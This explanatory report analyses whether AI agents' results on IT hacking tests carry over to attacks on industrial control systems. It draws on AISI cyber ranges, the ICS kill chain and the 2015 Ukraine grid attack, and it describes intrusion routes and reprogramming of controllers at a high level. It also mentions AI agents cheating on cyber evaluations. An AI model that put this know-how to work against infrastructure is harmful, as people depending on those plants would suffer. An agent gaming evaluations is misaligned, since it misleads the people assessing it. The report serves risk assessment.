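# Do AI hacking results on IT systems carry over to industrial control systems?

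## What operational technology is and what it would mean for IT results to transfer

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment and processes. It runs pumps in water works, turbines in power stations, robots on assembly lines and the heating in most modern buildings. Information technology (IT) is the office computers, servers and networks that store and process data. The two once had little in common, because OT ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how cheap Ethernet and Internet Protocol devices and standard operating systems are replacing that older equipment. OT is now more like IT and less isolated.

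An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Agents now complete many hacking tests built from ordinary office computers and networks. Whether the same agents could attack a power station effectively is a separate question, and it is hard to answer partly because people can mean different things when they say a result "transfers". Loosely, transfer is how well performance on IT tests predicts performance against operational technology (OT). A more precise definition requires some knowledge of how a plant's equipment fits together and how an attack on it unfolds.

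### A water tank and its control system

In a small town's water system, a pump fills a tank on a hill and the townspeople draw water from it. A sensor in the tank sends the water level to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, repeating cycle. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and switches the pump on or off. The pump is an actuator, a part that acts on the physical process, and the sensor, controller and actuator together form a control loop. According to Stouffer and colleagues, such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. They can run without anyone watching, and small PLC systems often have no central server or operator's screen.

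In this town, the operator interface (HMI, for human-machine interface) is a screen that shows the water level and the state of the pump and lets an operator change the set point. Engineers normally rewrite the PLC's program from a separate computer, the engineering workstation, which usually runs Windows and holds the software used to program controllers.

The town has other tanks, some of them miles away. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) server lets operators watch and command all of them from one control centre. It polls each PLC at set intervals (the handbook's examples are five and sixty seconds), raises alarms, and can send new set points. A database called a historian stores the readings. Staff in the town's offices want those readings for planning and maintenance, so the town connects the control centre to the office network.

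Many plants also have a safety system, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from everything else, though some newer products combine safety and control. The tank has a simpler device with a similar purpose, a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump regardless of what the PLC commands.

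The Purdue model is the usual way to map this equipment. *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation* (Garton, 2019), a paper by a pipeline-company author for an oil and gas study, traces the model to a Purdue University laboratory in December 1990. It was originally meant to help companies integrate their systems, but security staff now use it largely to decide where to separate them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies, calls the model "still a widely accepted framework". The levels below follow that guidance, except for Level 3.5, which comes from Garton's table.

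| Level | Typical equipment | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Email, billing, planning |
| 3.5 | Demilitarised zone (DMZ) | A server with a copy of the readings |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historians | The historian |
| 2 | SCADA systems, operator interfaces | SCADA server, HMI, engineering workstation |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump |

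Versions of the Purdue model differ in what they place at the lowest levels. Garton reserves Level 0 for the physical process and puts sensing devices in Level 1. He also notes that companies added the DMZ, a buffer network between the office and the plant, to the original design as their IT and OT became more connected.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the connections between them. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. A stricter option is a unidirectional gateway, which lets data pass only one way. Some owners rely on an air gap, the absence of any network connection. In practice, plants implement these measures to varying degrees.

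Beyond the DMZ, the SCADA server, the HMI and the engineering workstation often run the same kinds of operating system as office machines, so an attacker's IT skills stay useful well into the OT network. The hardware becomes truly unfamiliar only at Level 1.

### Why plants run old and weakly protected equipment

Office security staff usually put confidentiality (keeping data secret) first, then integrity (keeping it correct), then availability (keeping it accessible). For OT, Stouffer and colleagues give the order as safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality. Elsewhere in the same handbook they name integrity ahead of availability and treat safety as an overriding concern, so the order of the middle two is not quite settled, but safety comes first and confidentiality last. A stranger learning that the tank is 70 per cent full does little harm compared with the tank being empty when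 a house catches fire.

A plant often cannot stop and restart equipment without disturbing production, whereas an office can usually tolerate restarting a faulty server. The plant's owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Owners therefore rarely make changes to their systems. According to the handbook, IT components last three to five years and OT components last 10 to 15, with some OT systems lasting more than 20.

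Patching is slow for the same reason. Both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it, and some old operating systems no longer get updates from the vendor. An owner may also be able to update a device but leave it in a known vulnerable state because of operational constraints. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with foreign partners in January 2026, calls this "self-established obsolescence".

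Weak authentication has two causes. The first is the age and size of the devices. Many lack password protection, encryption or error logging, and may not have the memory or computing power to add them later. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, notes more generally that engineers designed many OT systems for safety and reliability, not cyber security. The second cause is a deliberate compromise. A login procedure must not obstruct an operator who has to act in an emergency, so the US handbook recommends access controls that are strict but do not hamper the operator.

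An unprotected OT controller is easier to compromise than a fully patched office server, provided the intruder can reach it. NCSC warns that obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents caused by low-skilled attackers. But it notes in the same guidance that expertise in obsolete products is hard to find. An AI agent whose skill comes from large amounts of text about common software may therefore be less capable against a twenty-year-old controller. This is an inference, and a test could prove it wrong.

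### The two stages of an industrial attack

In 2011, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion into an IT network as a chain of steps, which they called the Cyber Kill Chain. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) argued that this chain did not fit attacks on industrial control systems (ICS, the largest family of OT) and proposed a longer, two-stage chain.

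Stage 1 is the intrusion:

- The attacker researches the target, partly from public sources.
- The attacker prepares a way in, such as a doctored document or stolen login details.
- The attacker breaks in and sets up a channel through which to send commands and receive data.
- The attacker then moves from machine to machine and collects information.

Assante and Lee liken this stage to a breach of an ordinary IT network. It differs in the information the attacker looks for, such as engineering documents and descriptions of the process. These are often stored on the business network, and the attacker will need them later.

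Stage 2 is the attack on the industrial system itself. The attacker first uses the stolen data to develop a capability for one specific installation. This work normally happens somewhere else, because only a brazen attacker would experiment on the live plant. The attacker then tests the capability on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. After testing, the attacker delivers the capability, installs it or modifies what is already there, and executes the attack. Stage 2 can begin long after Stage 1 ends.

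How hard Stage 2 is depends on what the attacker wants. On Assante and Lee's scale, simple disruption is at the easy end, manipulating the process in a designed way is much harder, and doing so while keeping the option of a repeat attack is harder still. They sort the possible effects into loss, denial and manipulation. For the tank, a blank operator's screen would be a loss of view, and a screen that shows a normal level while the tank drains would be a manipulation of view. Blanking the screen is mostly an IT problem, but to fake a convincing level, the attacker needs to know how the level normally changes from minute to minute.

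Their two case studies, Havex and Stuxnet, both completed Stage 1, but only Stuxnet is known to have gone on to Stage 2. Havex was malicious software that gathered data on control systems from thousands of sites, in a campaign that lasted at least three years. In one version, the attackers hid it inside installers for industrial software, so engineers carried it past the network's defences. The attackers may have wanted only to spy, so the lack of a documented Stage 2 doesn't show that they tried one and failed. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. Investigators believe that its makers collected data for years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the engineers on site.

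The stages are not a strict sequence. An attacker can skip Stage 1 if control equipment is reachable from the internet, or if the necessary information has already leaked from a supplier. Stage 1 can also do physical harm by accident. A routine search for machines on a control network can interrupt necessary communications or make communication cards fail, so a clumsy agent with no Stage 2 ability could still stop a plant.

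The paper is a 2015 framework for defenders with two worked cases, and it acknowledges that forensic evidence from industrial intrusions is sparse. Its claim that Stage 2 requires extensive knowledge of the particular plant is expert judgement. The claim seems sound for attacks as precise as Stuxnet, but less clearly so for cruder ones.

The "IT stage" is the part of an attack that gets through ordinary computers, and the "OT stage" is the part that acts on the control system. These nearly match Stages 1 and 2, but Stage 1 ends only once the attacker has compromised the control system's security, and some of the work before that point may take place inside the control network.

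### How an agent takes a hacking test

Most hacking tests for AI take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained exercise that the contestant solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The exercise might be a website with a faulty login page, an encrypted message or a small program with a bug. Human hackers competed at CTFs long before language models did. They are easy to mark because the submitted text either matches the flag or does not.

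A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated network with several machines, user accounts and sometimes active defences, where someone can safely attempt an attack of many steps. The contestant may have to break into one computer, find a password there, use it to enter a second, and continue towards a final objective. Examiners can count the steps completed as well as check whether the contestant reached the objective.

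A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model a written goal and a description of the tools, which typically include a command line. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a real or simulated machine and returns the output as text. The model uses that output to choose the next command. This continues until the agent submits a flag, reaches the objective or uses up its allowed steps, time or money.

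The loop suits the IT stage well because a computer returns text within seconds of most commands, a wrong guess usually does no harm, and the examiners can restore the whole network for another try. The tank responds more slowly, through a change in its water level. A range that reproduces only the victim's network also leaves out most of Stage 2, because the development and validation that Assante and Lee describe happen on the attacker's own premises. To test an agent on that work, designers would have to supply a separate test environment with copies of the controllers and some model of the process.

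### Three claims that "transfer" can make

When somebody asserts that IT hacking results carry over to OT, the assertion may be any of three, and they need different evidence.

**Shared skills.** The weakest claim about transfer is that attacks on OT use some of the same skills as attacks on IT, such as reading unfamiliar documentation, writing scripts, finding stored passwords and interpreting network traffic. This claim is also the hardest to doubt, because Stage 1 relies largely on these skills and the computers at Level 2 are often ordinary ones.

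IT results transfer in the sense of **prediction across models** if models with higher IT scores also tend to have higher OT scores. Testing this requires scores that vary on both tests. If every model scores zero on the OT test, or every model gets full marks on the IT test, the correlation can't be calculated. IT and OT scores might also rise together even if hacking practice contributed nothing to the OT score, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything. Chemistry scores might then predict OT scores nearly as well.

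The strongest claim about transfer is that an agent able to complete an IT test would also complete a comparable OT test. Readers may infer this from a headline about an agent that has taken over a simulated company network.

An agent can use the same skills in the IT and OT parts of a test, yet passing the IT part implies nothing about whether it will pass the OT part. Suppose a range contains the town's office network and a simulated tank, with two objectives: reach the engineering workstation, then make the tank overflow. The agent gets through the office machines, finds an engineer's login details and opens the workstation, so it passes the first objective. It then reads the project files and writes a short script, as it did a dozen times on the way in, to raise the set point. The PLC accepts the change, and the pump keeps running until the float switch near the rim cuts the power. An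 alarm sounds and the operator goes to check. The tank is full but hasn't overflowed, so the agent has not met the second objective.

The agent had the IT skills it needed but lacked process knowledge, an understanding of how this particular plant behaves and therefore what a change to it would do. The switch has no network address, so a search of the network would not have found it, but a retired pump operator with no hacking skills would have known it was there.

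IT results can predict which models will do better on OT tasks even when success rates do not carry over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four agents complete 20, 40, 60 and 90 per cent of a set of IT tasks, and 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent of a set of OT tasks. The agents rank in the same order on both sets, so someone who knew only the IT scores could pick out the most worrying agent but would not know that it fails 92 per cent of the OT tasks.

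For an attack that has to come through the office, the relation between the stages is a product:

P(whole attack) = P(IT stage succeeds) × P(OT stage succeeds, given that the IT stage did)

If the strongest agent gets through the IT stage of an attack with probability 0.9, and from there through the OT stage with probability 0.08, it completes the attack with probability 0.072. A perfect IT score would raise that only to 0.08. Once agents are near the top of the IT tests, further gains there can hardly raise the chance of completing the attack. That chance then depends almost entirely on the probability of getting through the OT stage, which an IT test does not measure.

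The formula holds only for that route. If a controller is exposed to the internet without a password, an attacker can skip the IT stage, and the chance of success depends only on the OT stage. An agent that would have failed in the office network could still have a high chance of crudely disrupting a badly protected device, so a poor IT score is very weak evidence that such a device is safe.

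## What a failed or completed test range reveals about each stage of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on a range called Cooling Tower, where an agent must get through ordinary computers (the IT stage) to attack a simulated industrial control system (the OT stage). No model could complete the range in April 2026, but in May one model did in three of ten attempts. Neither the failures nor the completions are strong evidence of whether AI has OT skill.

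### AISI's task suite and its two ranges

AISI's smaller tests are capture-the-flag tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of them at four levels of difficulty. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest level as suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The highest level typically requires at least ten years' experience.

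The best models can now complete most of the tasks in this suite. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

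AISI estimates that six tasks in the suite would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure how much text a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledged in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that some of the latest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure. Near that limit, the suite can't distinguish the leading models from one another. It also can't rank them for attacks on a power station, since none of the skills AISI lists for it are specific to industrial equipment.

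AISI also builds ranges. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said this was because public capture-the-flag tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

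In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder and Digital Watch report that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI gave 3 of 10 in its May post and did not explain the change.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, the industrial range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's April and May posts do not list the seven steps or show where the IT part ends, which limits what anyone can conclude from the scores.

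AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck on IT sections of the range. GPT-5.5 also failed, and The Decoder, citing AISI, attributes that failure to the upstream IT steps as well. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

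### Failing before the control system

An agent's chance of completing the Cooling Tower range is its IT pass rate times its OT pass rate in the runs that reach the OT part. The same formula applies to an attack that comes through the office.

Suppose an agent gets through the IT stage in 5 per cent of its runs, and through the OT stage in 90 per cent of the runs that reach it. The agent is excellent at attacking control systems, but it completes only 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent of its runs. If an examiner gave it ten attempts, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.955 to the tenth power, or about 63 per cent, and the examiner would then have to report that the agent could not complete the range.

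A second agent with the same IT pass rate might succeed in only 10 per cent of the runs that reach the OT stage. The chance that it fails all ten attempts would be about 95 per cent. The table shows the chance of ten failures in ten attempts for both kinds of agent as the IT pass rate rises. All its figures are worked examples, not measurements.

| IT pass rate | Ten failures if the OT pass rate is 90% | Ten failures if the OT pass rate is 10% |
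|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 95% |
| 20% | 14% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 60% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | 39% |

At an IT pass rate of 5 per cent, ten failures barely distinguish the two agents. An examiner who began with a 50 per cent estimate that the agent is strong on OT should lower it only to about 40 per cent. At an IT pass rate of 90 per cent, the same ten failures would almost rule out the strong agent. A score of zero on an industrial range is therefore good evidence of poor OT skill only if the agent usually reaches the OT stage.

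Where the runs stopped also matters. If all ten runs in the logs ended among the office machines, the examiner should keep the chance that the agent is strong at 50 per cent, because a strong and a weak agent would be equally likely to produce those logs. If exactly one run reached the controls and failed there, that run alone lowers the chance to 10 per cent.

If none of the runs reached the OT stage, they can't show whether IT and OT skills go together. Failure at an earlier stage could still be indirect evidence of weakness in OT, since an agent that can't find a stored password on an office server may well struggle to find one on an engineering workstation. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the two skills go together, which is the question the range was supposed to help answer.

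AISI rightly cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure in April does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking OT, given where it got stuck. GPT-5.5's failure on Cooling Tower is likewise no evidence either way about its ability with industrial protocols, because it stumbled on the IT steps. The personal blog monkfrom.earth followed its account of that failure with the remark that these protocols are "unfamiliar territory", which may well be true but does not follow from the result. Nor do April's results suggest that either model would have done well once it reached the controls.

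It is a little surprising that Mythos Preview could not get through the IT part of a seven-step range, because in the same round of tests it took over an entire corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step range. But each range's designers decide what counts as a step, so seven steps need not be easier than 32. Success on one IT test did not carry over to the IT part of another, so an IT score is an uncertain guide even to the first factor in the formula.

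It is often unclear why a run stalls. AISI notes that the record of completed steps does not show whether an agent lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. A run can also end too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The April ranges had a budget of 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

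On a range with two stages, both stages share one token budget. An agent that uses 90 million tokens on the office machines has 10 million left for the control system, and it might fail there even though it would have succeeded with the full budget. The OT factor in the formula can therefore change from test to test, depending on the budget and on what the agent found on the way in, such as an engineer's notes.

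More tokens might also help less in the OT stage. AISI found that larger budgets helped most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding and hacking, and suggested that they may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Feedback from industrial processes can be delayed. For example, a change to a water tank's pump can take many minutes to show in the water level. If the pattern holds for these processes, a larger budget would raise the IT factor more than the OT factor, but this is a guess because AISI did not test it on physical processes.

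### How much three completions establish

A completed run is much more informative than an upstream failure, because the agent must have passed both stages. In the formula, the chance of completing the range can't be higher than either factor. If the newer checkpoint's true completion rate on Cooling Tower is 30 per cent, it must get through the OT stage in at least 30 per cent of the runs that reach that stage.

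Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true completion rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. The 95 per cent interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 completions in 10 runs, and about 31 to 83 per cent for 6 in 10.

The two scores do not establish that the checkpoint's completion rates differ between corporate and industrial targets, let alone that it is half as good against industrial ones. The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the underlying rates differ, but a direct comparison also fails to establish a difference. If nine completions fell at random among twenty runs, ten on each range, they would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time.

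A real difference could still exist. If the true rates were 60 and 30 per cent, AISI would need about 42 runs on each range for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Cost does not look like a severe obstacle. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 84 runs across both ranges would cost about $7,100, though a newer model may cost more.

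More runs would settle whether one range is harder for this model than the other. They would not settle whether OT is harder than IT, because Cooling Tower contains an IT stage of its own. The reported score of 3 in 10 is compatible with very different performances at the controls:

- All ten runs reached the OT stage and three got through it. The observed OT pass rate is then 30 per cent, and every failure happened at the control system.
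- Five runs reached it and three got through, for an OT pass rate of 60 per cent.
- Three runs reached it and all three got through. The observed OT pass rate is 100 per cent, and the industrial part was the easier one.

Even in the third case, the OT pass rate would be uncertain because so few runs would have reached the OT stage. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 3 attempts runs from about 44 to 100 per cent. Without knowing how many runs reached that stage, we can only say that the checkpoint's OT pass rate on this range could be anywhere from about 11 to 100 per cent. In May, AISI published a step-by-step curve for The Last Ones but only the number of completions for Cooling Tower.

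Better IT skill alone could explain why Mythos Preview's first completions came in May rather than April. The earlier version stopped in the IT sections, so it may already have had the OT skill and never had a chance to use it. The completions therefore don't show that the model learned to attack control systems in those few weeks.

Chance could also have contributed. AISI's April post does not give the number of attempts on Cooling Tower. If there were ten and all failed, chance alone would put all three later completions in the second set of ten attempts about 11 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint's higher count on The Last Ones makes a real improvement more likely, but that rise, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, also comes from a small sample.

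The May result is evidence against the strong view that language-model agents entirely lack what an industrial attack needs, since one agent completed the whole attack several times, at least on this simulation. It is also consistent with the idea that better IT performance brings better results on industrial ranges, but one model with a score above zero is not enough to estimate a correlation. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had similar scores on the narrow suite and both failed Cooling Tower, apparently at the IT stage, so they add only two zeros to the comparison.

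### One simulated plant

The intervals above describe what would happen if AISI ran the same checkpoint on Cooling Tower repeatedly, not what would happen at other plants. Cooling Tower is a sample of one plant, however many times the agent attacks it. Industrial sites differ in their equipment, their networks and the processes they control, so an agent might succeed every time at one simulated plant and never at the next. AISI shows some of this caution when it treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons based on the narrow suite, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

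Test ranges are also designed to contain a route to the objective. AISI's experts arrange the hosts, services and vulnerabilities of its ranges into sequential attack chains, so an agent that keeps searching has something to find, and each step leads to another. Some real plants may have no route that the agent can use, while others may have an easier one than any designer would think to include, such as a controller connected straight to the internet.

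The ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the score on Cooling Tower doesn't account for the chance of getting that access. A fuller version of the formula would multiply the other factors by that chance. Cooling Tower also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In May, AISI described its ranges as small, undefended networks.

The difficulty of the OT stage depends on what the range simulates. In the example of the town's water tank, an agent raised the set point and failed because a float switch cut the power to the pump. In a range that modelled the tank, the pump and the PLC but not the switch, the same agent would have overflowed the simulated tank and passed without needing any process knowledge. Including the switch would have tested whether the agent knew to expect one. AISI's April and May posts do not describe the simulated process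 in Cooling Tower or its protective devices, so we can't tell how much the three completions depended on knowledge of networks, of controllers and of the plant.

An agent may also reach an objective by a route the designers did not intend. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Nothing in the May post suggests that the Cooling Tower completions involved cheating. But if an agent used an IT technique to bypass the industrial part of a range, the score would overstate its OT skill, and someone would have to read the individual runs to find out.

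Lastly, a physical controller may behave in ways that the programmers of a simulated one did not expect. Other tests use real equipment, such as the one on an industrial testbed described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

For these reasons, Cooling Tower is better evidence of what an agent can do at least once than of how often it would succeed at a given plant. Even so, a plant owner who had assumed that no AI agent could carry an intrusion through to the control system would have to drop that assumption or explain why their plant is harder to attack than the simulated one.

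### Later models and much stronger IT scores

We found no Cooling Tower result for a later model, and no title in AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions one. In its July study of models whose parameters anyone can download, AISI reported that its findings on The Last Ones were "broadly consistent" with those on its other ranges, but it did not name Cooling Tower or give figures. A later score may exist in the documents that developers publish with new models, which sometimes include outside test results.

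AI models continued to make progress on corporate networks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable models in earlier tests had finished it in 6 and 7 of 10. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on that range, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

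AISI has since built harder ranges. In the hardest, Zero Energy, the agent must gain administrative control of the research network at a simulated company doing sensitive research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones a few months earlier, never completed Zero Energy.

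These scores are unusually consistent. For 12 completions in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is about 76 to 100 per cent. But a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and AISI plans to test separate starting positions outside and inside the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff responding to the attack, and that AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation.

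Zero Energy has no reported industrial stage, so the new scores give no direct information about the OT factor. They do affect how much one could infer from a Cooling Tower score. If GPT-6.2 Astra got through the IT part of that range nearly every time, its completion rate would be close to its OT pass rate, and 3 completions in 10 would mean that most of its failures happened at the control system. The Mythos checkpoint had the same score in May, but it was unclear whether most of its failures happened there. It is uncertain whether Astra would get through the IT part that reliably, because Mythos Preview took over one simulated office network in April but got stuck in another.

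## Crossing from the office network to the control network

An intruder who controls a company's office network and wants to reach its plant usually meets more Windows machines, passwords that work in several places, remote-access software, and firewalls that let a few connections through. Tests on simulated corporate networks already require the skills to deal with these, so IT skill should carry over more directly to this crossing than to any later part of an industrial attack. The best historical evidence for this is the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which people carried out without AI, though they needed more than IT skill.

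### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional Ukrainian distribution companies. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American electricity companies, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, combines public reports with SANS's own analysis. Two of its three writers, Assante and Lee, had proposed the two-stage model of industrial attacks in 2015.

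The attack began with emails to office staff. The attached documents displayed a prompt to switch on macros, which are small programs inside a document, and the macros installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The intruders seem to have had access for more than six months before the power cuts. They collected login details and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections for remote users. These VPNs apparently required no proof of identity beyond a password.

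Inside the control networks, the intruders learned to use the software that dispatchers use to run a regional grid, which was a different product at each of the three companies. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers at 27 or more substations, hitting all three companies within 30 minutes. They did this through remote-administration tools already on the operators' computers or through a remote copy of the operators' own software.

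E-ISAC and SANS saw no exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in the incident. None of the malware could have caused the outage by itself. The intruders wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of communication devices at the substations to slow the repair. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours.

Most of this is patient IT work: deceptive emails, stolen passwords and remote access. The physical effect was also simple to produce, because opening the right breaker cuts off customers' power, and the operators' screens were designed partly for opening breakers. The attack on the process itself probably belongs near the easy end of Assante and Lee's scale of difficulty.

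The attackers still had to learn three unfamiliar control products and find the devices worth disabling. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and their ability to synchronise an attack on several sites. They also judged, with high confidence, that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. An IT test would not measure this Stage 2 work.

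CISA's team could not independently review the technical evidence, and it was less sure than E-ISAC and SANS that the attackers had used BlackEnergy to get in. But in both accounts, people opened the breakers remotely using legitimate tools and software.

An AI agent repeating the attack would face a difficulty that a human intruder does not, which is using operators' software made up of diagrams and buttons. Most hacking tests give the agent a command line, so an agent could score very well on them and still be clumsy with a mouse pointer on a crowded diagram of a substation. Models can now operate graphical software to some extent, so this may be a small obstacle, but IT hacking scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle it.

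### What an engineering workstation gives an intruder

The attackers in Ukraine needed only the operators' screens, but an engineering workstation can offer an intruder much more. It typically holds copies of the programs that run in the plant's controllers, a list of those controllers and their network addresses, the names of the sensors and actuators, and sometimes saved passwords. It also has the vendor's programming software and a permitted connection to the controllers.

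Engineers normally program controllers from this computer, so a controller accepts new programs from it. Anyone who takes over the workstation can therefore often change what a controller does without finding a flaw in the controller. In the water tank example, the intruder could read the pump's program, see the set point and alarm limits, and send back an altered version just as an engineer would. At some plants, taking over the workstation is not enough, because the controller requires its own password or has a key switch that someone on site must turn before it will accept a change.

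Owners can set tighter limits on what each operator's workstation can control. E-ISAC and SANS suggested that one workstation might control only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones. An intruder would then need access to both workstations to black out the whole region.

The industrial security company Dragos reported that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 identifying engineering workstations and copying configuration and alarm files. An attacker can learn a great deal from these files, which describe what the controllers should do, but the float switch in the water tank might not appear in any of them. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* therefore goes too far when it concludes from Dragos' annual review that such attackers no longer have to guess how a process behaves.

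Many owners treat engineering workstations and operator interfaces as ordinary Windows machines. According to the same review, companies repeatedly classed ransomware attacks as IT incidents even when the affected machines supported industrial operations. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) The disruption often came through servers on the network boundary that ran historians or engineering software. Dragos counted more than 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware groups in 2025. That figure does not show how many plants stopped, but the cases suggest that criminals with no interest in controllers can halt production by accident. IT skill can therefore carry over almost completely to crude disruption.

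The review also describes a division of labour among more capable attackers. A group that Dragos calls SYLVANITE breaks in through internet-facing systems and hands the access to others. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* calls this a "paired model", in which the second group has deep expertise in industrial control systems. This is only mild evidence that IT and industrial skills are separate. The first group would have less reason to hand over access if IT skill were enough for an industrial attack, but people also specialise to save time. An AI agent might have both skills, or an attacker might use an agent for the break-in and people for the rest.

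### Old operating systems

Plants rarely replace their equipment, so a control-room computer may still have a flaw that office staff patched on their own machines years ago. E-ISAC and SANS suspected but did not confirm that the Ukrainian companies ran both Windows XP and Windows 7. Microsoft had stopped issuing regular security updates for XP in April 2014, more than a year and a half before the attack.

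Language models should be well suited to attacking old Windows versions. People have publicly documented the weaknesses of these versions for years, and much of that text is probably in the models' training data. Finding a new flaw in a fully patched server is much harder than recognising an old one, so an agent that does poorly on the hardest IT tasks could still do well against a neglected workstation.

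The attacker's tools may also fail on old machines. A program built for current versions of Windows may not start on XP. Python, the language agents use for many of their scripts, dropped support for XP in 2015, and XP did not originally come with PowerShell, the scripting tool used for much modern Windows administration. Up-to-date software often rejects the outdated forms of encryption that an old machine offers, so the two may fail to connect. Some old machines also have too little memory to run the tools.

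Scanning is another weak point because it can interrupt a plant's communications and misidentify equipment. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that ordinary IT discovery tools often lack the protocol knowledge to identify control equipment accurately. The warning is for defenders making an inventory, but it applies equally to an intruder who uses similar tools. An AI agent that trusts such a tool might, for example, mistake a controller for a printer.

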